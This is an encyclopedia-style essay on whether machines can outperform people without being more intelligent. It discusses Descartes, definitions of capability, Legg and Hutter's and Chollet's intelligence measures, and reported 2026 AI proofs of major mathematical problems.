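# Capability and intelligence: can a machine outperform people without being more intelligent?

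## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine can outperform people without being more intelligent than they are. René Descartes took up the question in part five of his *Discourse on Method* (1637). One of his examples was a clock made only of wheels and weights, which measures the hours more exactly than a person can, however careful, though nobody supposes that it has a mind. Many animals also outdo people in some of their actions, but Descartes denied that this proved anything about their minds. If it did, he wrote, "it would thence follow that they possessed greater reason than any of us", and they would then surpass people in everything else too, which they do not.

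Many more examples have appeared since. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Leading AI systems now match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The question of what such results show about intelligence is separate from the more famous question of whether machines can think at all, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the two. For example, someone may believe that a chess program thinks in a small way and still consider it far less intelligent than a child.

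### Descartes's inference

Descartes supposes the opposite of what he wants to prove and draws something false from it. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that outdoing people at some task proves that an animal has reason.
2. The animal does the task better than any person, so by the same measure it has more reason than any person.
3. Reason is a "universal instrument", of use on every occasion, so a creature with more of it would do better at everything.
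4. But the same animals show no skill at all in many other actions.
5. So outdoing people at a task does not prove that an animal has reason.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that reason is universal. Descartes had laid the basis for this claim a little earlier in the same part of the *Discourse*, where he imagines machines in human shape. He thought such a machine would need a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life. So he offered two tests for telling it from a person. First, it would never arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it. Second, however well it did some things, it would fail at others, and these failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

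A person can reason better than her neighbours and still lose to them at swimming, or at Greek if she has never studied it. Strength, senses and practice also affect how well someone does, so more reason need not bring superiority at everything. At most it brings an advantage in tasks that depend on reasoning, when other things are equal. The argument still holds in this weaker form, at least for clocks, because a clock does not converse at all.

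Descartes also goes beyond his five steps when he concludes that animals have no reason at all. The steps show only that one superior performance does not prove that an animal has reason. An animal might have a little reason that works only in a few kinds of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that machines' isolated high-level abilities may be "genuine intelligence, albeit piecemeal and low-level". Descartes had other grounds for his stronger conclusion, chiefly that animals do not talk.

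Descartes returned to the subject in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which the web page *Descartes on the significance of language* reprints. He adds there that animals surpass people only in actions that people perform without thinking, such as parrying a blow. If he is right, outperforming people at these actions is not evidence of thought, because the actions don't require it. The letter mentions the clock again, but this explanation fits it badly, since a person without a clock has to use judgement to tell the time. The explanation fits a pocket calculator even less well, because most people have to think hard to multiply two large numbers, yet few of them believe the calculator thinks.

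Descartes claimed that a creature with more reason would excel at everything, but this does not imply that anything that excels at everything has more reason. He did not need to settle whether it does, because he thought no machine could excel at everything. A machine that answered sensibly whatever anyone said to it and could do everything people can do would pass both of his tests. Anyone who still refused to call it intelligent would need grounds other than its failures.

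### Performance, capability and the neighbouring terms

Much of the disagreement about machines comes from confusing what a system did once, what it can do, and how intelligent it is. Task performance is how well a system does a given task on a given occasion. A capability is what a system can reliably do when given a task under suitable conditions. The distinction matters when deciding whether a particular machine has a particular capability.

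The most careful account is Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). In what they call a crude summary, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so the evidence has to cover a range of vases. If he misjudges one in a badly lit room, that doesn't mean he has lost the ability. Even a perfect record can mislead, because Kevin may have already seen every vase in the test with its label, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

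AI researchers run into each of these problems. Rewording a request can raise or lower a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Models also often succeed by the wrong method. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Three simple rules of thumb could largely explain its scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples designed so that these rules gave wrong answers.

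The full definition handles these cases by adding a condition. A model *M* is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions *B* (such as the wording of the request and the procedure for picking the output), *M* reliably succeeds at X across many instances of the task when doing X is the end that best explains its output. "Trying" to do X means only that doing X is the end that best explains the output, and Harding and Sharadin take no stand on whether models are agents.

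They also propose a way to check the if-clause from behaviour. If a model is attempting X, its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, so it would not count as an attempt at addition. An evaluator discards the non-attempts and measures how often the remaining attempts succeed. If very few attempts remain, the evidence is weak.

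A looser definition is available. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper, a capability is present when a model's average score over a spread of questions and phrasings stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. There is no clause about trying. Kevin's habit of sorting by condition would pass, provided that the forgeries in circulation really were shabby. For a buyer of vases that may be good enough. For the present question it is not, because whether a success came about in the right way is one of the things in dispute. (Some engineers use "capability" for something else again, namely meeting a specification: Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, defines it as the reliable satisfaction of explicit requirements, and holds that a highly intelligent model can lack it.)

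Even on the stricter account, having a capability does not establish intelligence. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and they suspect that "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. Distinguishing them may require looking inside the model. This limits the test, but it also makes "capability" a useful word, because two people can agree on everything a machine is capable of and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

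A skill is a capability confined to one kind of task. It can be learned, like a pianist's playing, or built in by designers, like a calculator's arithmetic. Generality is the breadth of tasks and settings over which a system succeeds. If Kevin has memorised a set of vases, he can work for an auctioneer who sells only those vases, but he would be useless to one who sells others. Generality in this sense doesn't depend on mechanism. A device with ten thousand specialised parts could have the same breadth as a device with one flexible method, though Descartes would have called only the flexible method reason. Power is the ability to change the world in a chosen direction, by any means, so a dull king may have more power than his cleverest subject.

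Intelligence has no neutral definition. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for general readers, gives two common ones: being able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and having a group of traits such as reasoning, planning, learning and communicating. A machine could be more intelligent than people by one definition and less intelligent by the other.

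### One task, many tasks, nearly all tasks

"Can a machine outperform people without being more intelligent?" is really three questions, depending on how much the machine does better.

Almost everyone agrees that a machine can outperform people at one task without being more intelligent. A clock, for example, tells the time better than its owner. Anyone who disagreed would have to say either that the clock is more intelligent than its owner or that it is "more intelligent at telling the time", which only repeats that it tells the time better.

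People disagree about whether a machine that outperforms them at many tasks is more intelligent than they are, partly because there is no settled way to count tasks. Multiplication could be one task, or a separate task for each pair of numbers. A law examination and a chemistry examination could be two tasks, or two instances of the single task of answering examination questions. Today's leading AI systems outperform people at many tasks, but their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, calls them "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Descartes would have recognised this pattern, but he would have had more trouble explaining how many tasks the systems do well.

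The question is hardest when a machine surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Someone who denies that it is more intelligent can point to little that it cannot do, so they need another reason. They might cite the way it produces its answers or the amount of training it needed to acquire its skills, or they might doubt that intelligence comes in degrees. But for someone who defines intelligence as success across tasks, the denial is close to a contradiction.

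People often confuse one version of the question with another. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic without being intelligent, which shows that being better at one task is not enough for intelligence. It leaves open whether being better at a much broader range of tasks would be enough. People commonly cite calculators to argue that an AI system that is better at law, chemistry and programming need not be intelligent either, which is fair only as a warning against hasty conclusions.

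### Four cases

Definitions of intelligence are easier to judge by what they imply about particular machines, and four cases bring out the differences well:

- A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person and can do almost nothing else.
- A superhuman Go program plays a single board game better than the best people, as AlphaGo, built by the Google subsidiary DeepMind, did when it beat the champion Lee Se-dol by four games to one in 2016 (the score is in Caltech's list of milestones).
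- A look-up table machine is an imaginary device that answers every question by retrieving a stored reply and works nothing out.
- A frontier language model of 2026 is one of the most capable general-purpose text systems of its time, and handles law, chemistry, programming and small talk with the same program.

The calculator and the Go program both have skills in the sense above, but developers train the Go program to play, whereas designers build the calculator's procedure into it. The look-up table machine does not exist and is unlikely to, but philosophers use it to ask whether behaviour alone can establish intelligence. Such a machine could still be capable. Harding and Sharadin remark that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, not just those in the test, it would seem fair to say that he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a table with no gaps would be capable of whatever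 its entries covered, and the dispute would be about whether it was intelligent.

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Later rounds of training reward replies that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, replies that a computer can confirm are correct. The model learns from data rather than from hand-written instructions for each subject.

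The public usually uses a larger system built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web. Anyone who compares "the AI" with a person therefore has to decide whether to compare a model or the whole system.

Researchers usually make such comparisons with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand chemistry questions and the percentage of correct answers. Because the set is fixed, different laboratories can use it and get comparable figures. But a benchmark records performance, which can understate or overstate capability. A single failed question may reflect ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". A high score may reflect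 memory. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), whose work Harding and Sharadin discuss, found that the language model GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems, so its score on them could not show whether it was doing more than recalling answers.

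## Intelligence as success across many tasks

On the simplest account of intelligence, an agent is intelligent to the degree that it succeeds at many different tasks, not only the fixed set in a benchmark. A machine that did better than people at nearly everything would then be more intelligent than people by definition.

### The case for breadth

People already judge one another in roughly this way. A teacher who thinks a pupil is intelligent has watched her follow arguments, pick up new material and correct her own mistakes. The teacher hasn't looked inside the pupil's head and wouldn't know what to look for. If the pupil did all this only when playing chess, the teacher would just call her good at chess.

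Breadth also explains why calculators and chess computers don't seem intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. The paper defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to what the agent does, such as a game, an examination or a job.

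A wide range of environments includes some that the agent has never met. An agent with a separate skill for each familiar task would do badly in those, so an agent that succeeds across the whole range has to learn what works as it goes along. On this view, a machine that coped with almost anything new would have Descartes's "universal instrument", whatever its parts were.

Suppose a machine gives better legal advice than lawyers, designs better bridges than engineers and learns an unfamiliar trade faster than any apprentice, but someone still thinks it lacks something these people have. If the missing thing affects what the machine can do, the machine will fail at some task, and a person who defines intelligence as success across many tasks can add that task to the list. If it has no such effect, it is unclear why it should be called intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if an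 agent never applied its intelligence to any goal, nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequence.

This won't persuade a critic who thinks that how a machine reaches its answers matters in itself. The defender cannot prove a definition, only show that it is useful. Psychologists face much the same problem with IQ tests. They disagree about whether the tests measure intelligence or only part of it, but the scores are stable and predict school results. A breadth score for machines would be similarly useful if it predicted how well they would do on tasks nobody had yet given them.

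### Legg and Hutter's measure

To turn their definition into a formula, Legg and Hutter picture an agent and its environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions, as treats do with a dog, because a machine may not understand a spoken request. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. A cleverer player would also keep count and change the guess if the coins seemed biased.

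The formula for an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments (those that a computer program could simulate) whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
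- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, averaged over chance events.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
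- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence: its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by the weight and added up over all of them.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

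*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, that doesn't explain why a test of intelligence should give simple environments most of the weight. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

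### How the weights decide the ranking

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Three environments, A, B and C, have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score | Score with the weights reversed |
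|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 | about 0.51 |

The generalist's first score is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so the specialist scores higher on a measure meant to reward breadth. If A has the smallest weight and C the largest, the generalist wins easily, even though neither agent has changed.

The weights can change in this way because they depend on the reference machine. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. A task that takes a long program in one language may be a single built-in command in another. The choice matters little for measuring the complexity of a long string of data, because switching machines changes the result by at most a fixed number of bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula puts the complexity in the exponent, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

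Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much scores on Hutter's own measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their test case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They imagine an environment in which the first action decides all future reward. The action AIXI would take brings no reward, and any other action brings the full reward for ever. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI now scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. With a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

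One objection is that these machines are rigged, and that a sensible measure would use a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to accept a new machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each run the other's programs with little extra code, but somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine.

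Another reply is to pick a reference machine by convention, as people did with the metre. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they built an approximate test because the exact score can't be computed. However, switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, unlike switching from metres to feet, which never changes who is taller.

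A better reply to the question of whether machines could be more intelligent than people is that some rankings don't depend on the weights. If a machine scored higher than people in A, B and C, its overall score would be higher whatever the weights were. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can outscore another in every computable environment, because someone can always define an environment that rewards exactly what the other agent does. But a list of tasks that people care about would leave out such contrived environments, and a machine could well outscore people on every task on that list.

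A machine that does better than people on nearly every task still comes out ahead under most weightings. Suppose it scores 0.1 more than people on 99 tasks and 0.5 less on one. People come out ahead only if that one task carries more than a sixth of the total weight. Someone might give that much weight to a single ability, such as judging what is worth doing, but they would have to justify it. The weighting problem is therefore serious when comparing a specialist with a generalist, or two systems with uneven abilities, but much less serious when a machine is better at almost everything.

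### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could outperform people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

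Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a mind that is merely faster does not seem to be more intelligent. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose each action. Two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one chooses them a thousand times faster.

In most real situations, however, events continue while an agent thinks. A chess player loses when her clock runs out, and a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after the patient has died has failed. The formula can account for this if each turn represents a fixed amount of time, so that a slow agent does nothing for many turns while it thinks. A faster agent then scores higher wherever time matters. Bostrom gives the example of a copy of a human mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Over a year it would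 complete more projects than a university department, so someone who defines intelligence as success across tasks has good reason to call it more intelligent than the person it copies.

More speed does not help a mind with problems it could never solve. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not. The extra speed would improve its results at catching balls, but it would still score zero in algebra. On the breadth view, then, speed adds to intelligence, but only up to the limit of what the mind could do with unlimited time. Adding more minds has a similar limit. A thousand ordinary chess players who vote on each move have more chances to spot a mistake, but they may all miss a plan that a grandmaster would see.

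### Evidence of human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue for the breadth view without a formula and answer the title's question with a yes. The four authors are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does.

They describe general intelligence as requiring both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as language, mathematics, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They concede that a calculator lacks general intelligence because it has depth in arithmetic but no breadth. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, and they don't count slow learning against a system.

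Their evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Its name comes from Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, the solution of PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
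- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that frontier language models already meet the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require models to reach the superhuman tier, because hardly any people would reach it.

Inferring intelligence from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. If a stranger talks sensibly about anything, solves hard problems in physics and law, and gives good practical advice, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. Luck could explain one good answer, and memory could explain good answers to questions she had seen before, but neither explains thousands of good answers to new questions of many kinds. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines, and they accuse sceptics of responding to each success by predicting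 a different failure. The philosophers Tim Maudlin and Edward Feser object that the right outputs don't show that a machine produced them by thinking.

This argument infers intelligence from success, so a better explanation of a machine's success could overturn the conclusion that it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence as success across environments, so once a machine has succeeded, no further fact about it could overturn that conclusion.

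The argument also sets only a minimum for general intelligence, so it does not rank those who meet it. Passing an expert examination may show that a machine has general intelligence, as it would for a person, without showing that it has more than people do. Chen and colleagues do, however, say that human general intelligence comes in degrees. If breadth and depth make a system generally intelligent, it is natural to suppose that more of both makes it more so. To be more intelligent than people, a machine would then have to surpass the best of them in many areas.

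### Machine mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is one of the clearest tests of depth, and progress there was sudden. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers withdrew a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, after it emerged that the model had only found solutions already in print (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). On 8 September 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

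The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof in parallel for 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In Bostrom's terms, the achievement came at least partly from speed and numbers, and it reveals little about how good a mathematician any single agent is.

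OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones. A successful check proves only the exact statement in the code, so people still have to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably still contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

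Mathematicians generally believe the result, and the Clay Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". It has not awarded a prize, and its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years. The proof uses an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes a later claim by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked with AI on the version without such a force. Outsiders could not fully check that claim in late November because the two had not released a file of numerical data it depends on.

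OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model, covering 372 groups of related results (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs that no computer has checked. Nobody outside the company has verified the whole collection.

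The best-verified result came from a different laboratory, Anthropic. On 20 November Alpöge, who works there, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared mathematics library certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. The Clay Institute had still not decided on a prize in early December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and no one yet fully understands the proof.

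A proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems as clear an example as any of the breakthroughs that the superhuman tier requires, but Alpöge and Claude share the credit for it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, and because they cover hundreds of problems, they are also evidence of its capability, which a single success does not establish. To judge how reliable the model is, outsiders would need to see its failures too, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model could not solve.

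The systems were much worse at explaining what they had found. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano as saying that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans". On the breadth view, explaining a proof is a separate task, and many human authors do it better. Failing at it lowers the total but doesn't cancel the credit for the proof. Some critics may instead see the failure as a sign that the model didn't understand its own proof.

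All of this is depth in a single area. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability needed for such proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which would make it more like the specialist in the table than its fame suggests. Claude and its rivals also have breadth, since they handle many other kinds of work, but anyone claiming that they are more intelligent than people in general would need comparable evidence from many other areas.

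### The four cases

The pocket calculator and the Go program each have a single skill, so on the breadth view neither is more intelligent than people. However, DeepMind later used one training procedure to produce superhuman programs for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. The procedure is broader than any of the programs it produces, so if either should be called somewhat intelligent, it is the procedure.

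The view's defenders disagree about the look-up table machine. Leike and Hutter prove that a table can score as close to AIXI as one likes by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough opening stretch, because whatever comes later hardly affects the total. Anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition must therefore call a big enough table extremely intelligent, although it works nothing out. They can add that nobody will ever build one, since with ten possible inputs at each turn, a table covering a hundred turns would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chen and colleagues can more easily avoid this conclusion, because they treat success as evidence of intelligence. Someone who learned that a machine was only retrieving stored replies would have a better explanation of its success and could withdraw the verdict. Chen and colleagues can also say that, since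 such a table cannot exist, it is never the best explanation of how a real machine answers so much.

The frontier language models of 2026 have general intelligence, according to Chen and colleagues, and their breadth sets them apart from calculators and Go programs. On the breadth view, whether they have more general intelligence than people is an empirical question. They surpass nearly everyone at proving theorems and on many examinations, but they still fail at some tasks that most people find simple. Because their performance is so uneven, the answer depends on how much weight each task gets. If the failures disappeared one by one, the weights would matter less and less, and eventually a defender of the breadth view would have to say that the models were more intelligent than people.

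## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

If two pupils get the same mark in Greek, one after a month of lessons and the other after five years, most teachers would say that the first is more intelligent. Several researchers similarly define intelligence as the ability to become good at something new with little help. On this definition, unlike on the breadth view, it matters how a machine acquired its abilities. A machine could outperform people at many tasks and still be less intelligent than they are, because it had needed far more help.

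### Buying skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the best-known version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data.

Suppose an engineer solves a question from an IQ test and builds the solution into a program. The program answers the question correctly, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written down a proof.

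Training data can have the same effect. Chollet describes a simple program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would fail as soon as the game changed. In 2019 he thought the leading systems were not very different. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

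A skill such as chess can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but almost no evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and whatever enabled her to learn it would also help her learn many other things. A chess program may have no such general ability. Chollet concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

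### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the final test differs from its training. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

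The three quantities in the fraction are all shares of the same length, which is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the range of valued tasks that the system is able to learn. The formula averages over them.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task.
- $\omega_T$ is the value that someone places on reaching that level.
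- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning everything that happens to the system while it trains on the task. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.
- $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. A system that often fails to reach the required skill loses marks here.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has only the system as it was at the start and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
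- $P_T$ stands for the system's priors, also between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution that was already in the system before training began.
- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant information in the training data that is still new to the system, added up over every step. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner needs to meet the same information again and again.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these, and Chollet gives a small example. A program has to label points on a line as true or false. In training it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test point is −0.1, which is also true, so the rule gives the wrong answer. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. A task's generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the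 simplest rule that fits the training data falls short on the test.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. He offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one.

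### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two systems, Fast and Slow, learn to recognise a plant disease from photographs of leaves and become equally accurate. Fast needs 10 photographs and Slow needs 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ both be 1, and assume both systems are certain to reach the required skill.

Each system starts with 10% of the solution, and each photograph offers 5% that the system does not yet have. Fast absorbs all of it, so it gets 50% from 10 photographs and has to get the remaining 40% by generalising. Slow absorbs only a little of each photograph, so the next one offers much the same information, and the total offered over 10,000 photographs is 500 times the length of the solution. The table adds a third system, which has the complete solution built in.

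| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 500.1 ≈ 0.0008 |
| Pre-programmed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are equally good at spotting the disease, but Fast scores more than 800 times as high as Slow, and the pre-programmed system scores zero.

The number of photographs lowers Slow's score only because Slow failed to absorb useful information from them. If 9,990 of them had been too blurred to be useful, they would not have counted in the formula, and Slow would have scored as high as Fast. In practice, a large and varied training set also lowers the generalisation difficulty, since any new leaf will probably resemble one in the set, and this would reduce Slow's score further.

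Chollet therefore argues that a fair comparison of intelligence needs systems that can learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. This comparison does not measure how good each could become with unlimited practice. Chollet sees no reason why people should be the most efficient learners possible, so he allows that machines could one day be more intelligent than people.

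### Novel goals and insufficient knowledge

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, agree that skill is not enough but define intelligence differently. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do so through computational algorithms. A test of either should use tasks that are new to the test-taker, who ideally should not even know what type of question to expect.

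A student who passes an examination after months of practising on past papers has shown achievement, but may or may not be especially intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai similarly argue that a model that passes examinations after training on vast numbers of examination questions shows artificial achievement or, in some cases, artificial expertise. They concluded in 2024 that the evidence for artificial intelligence, as they define it, was much weaker.

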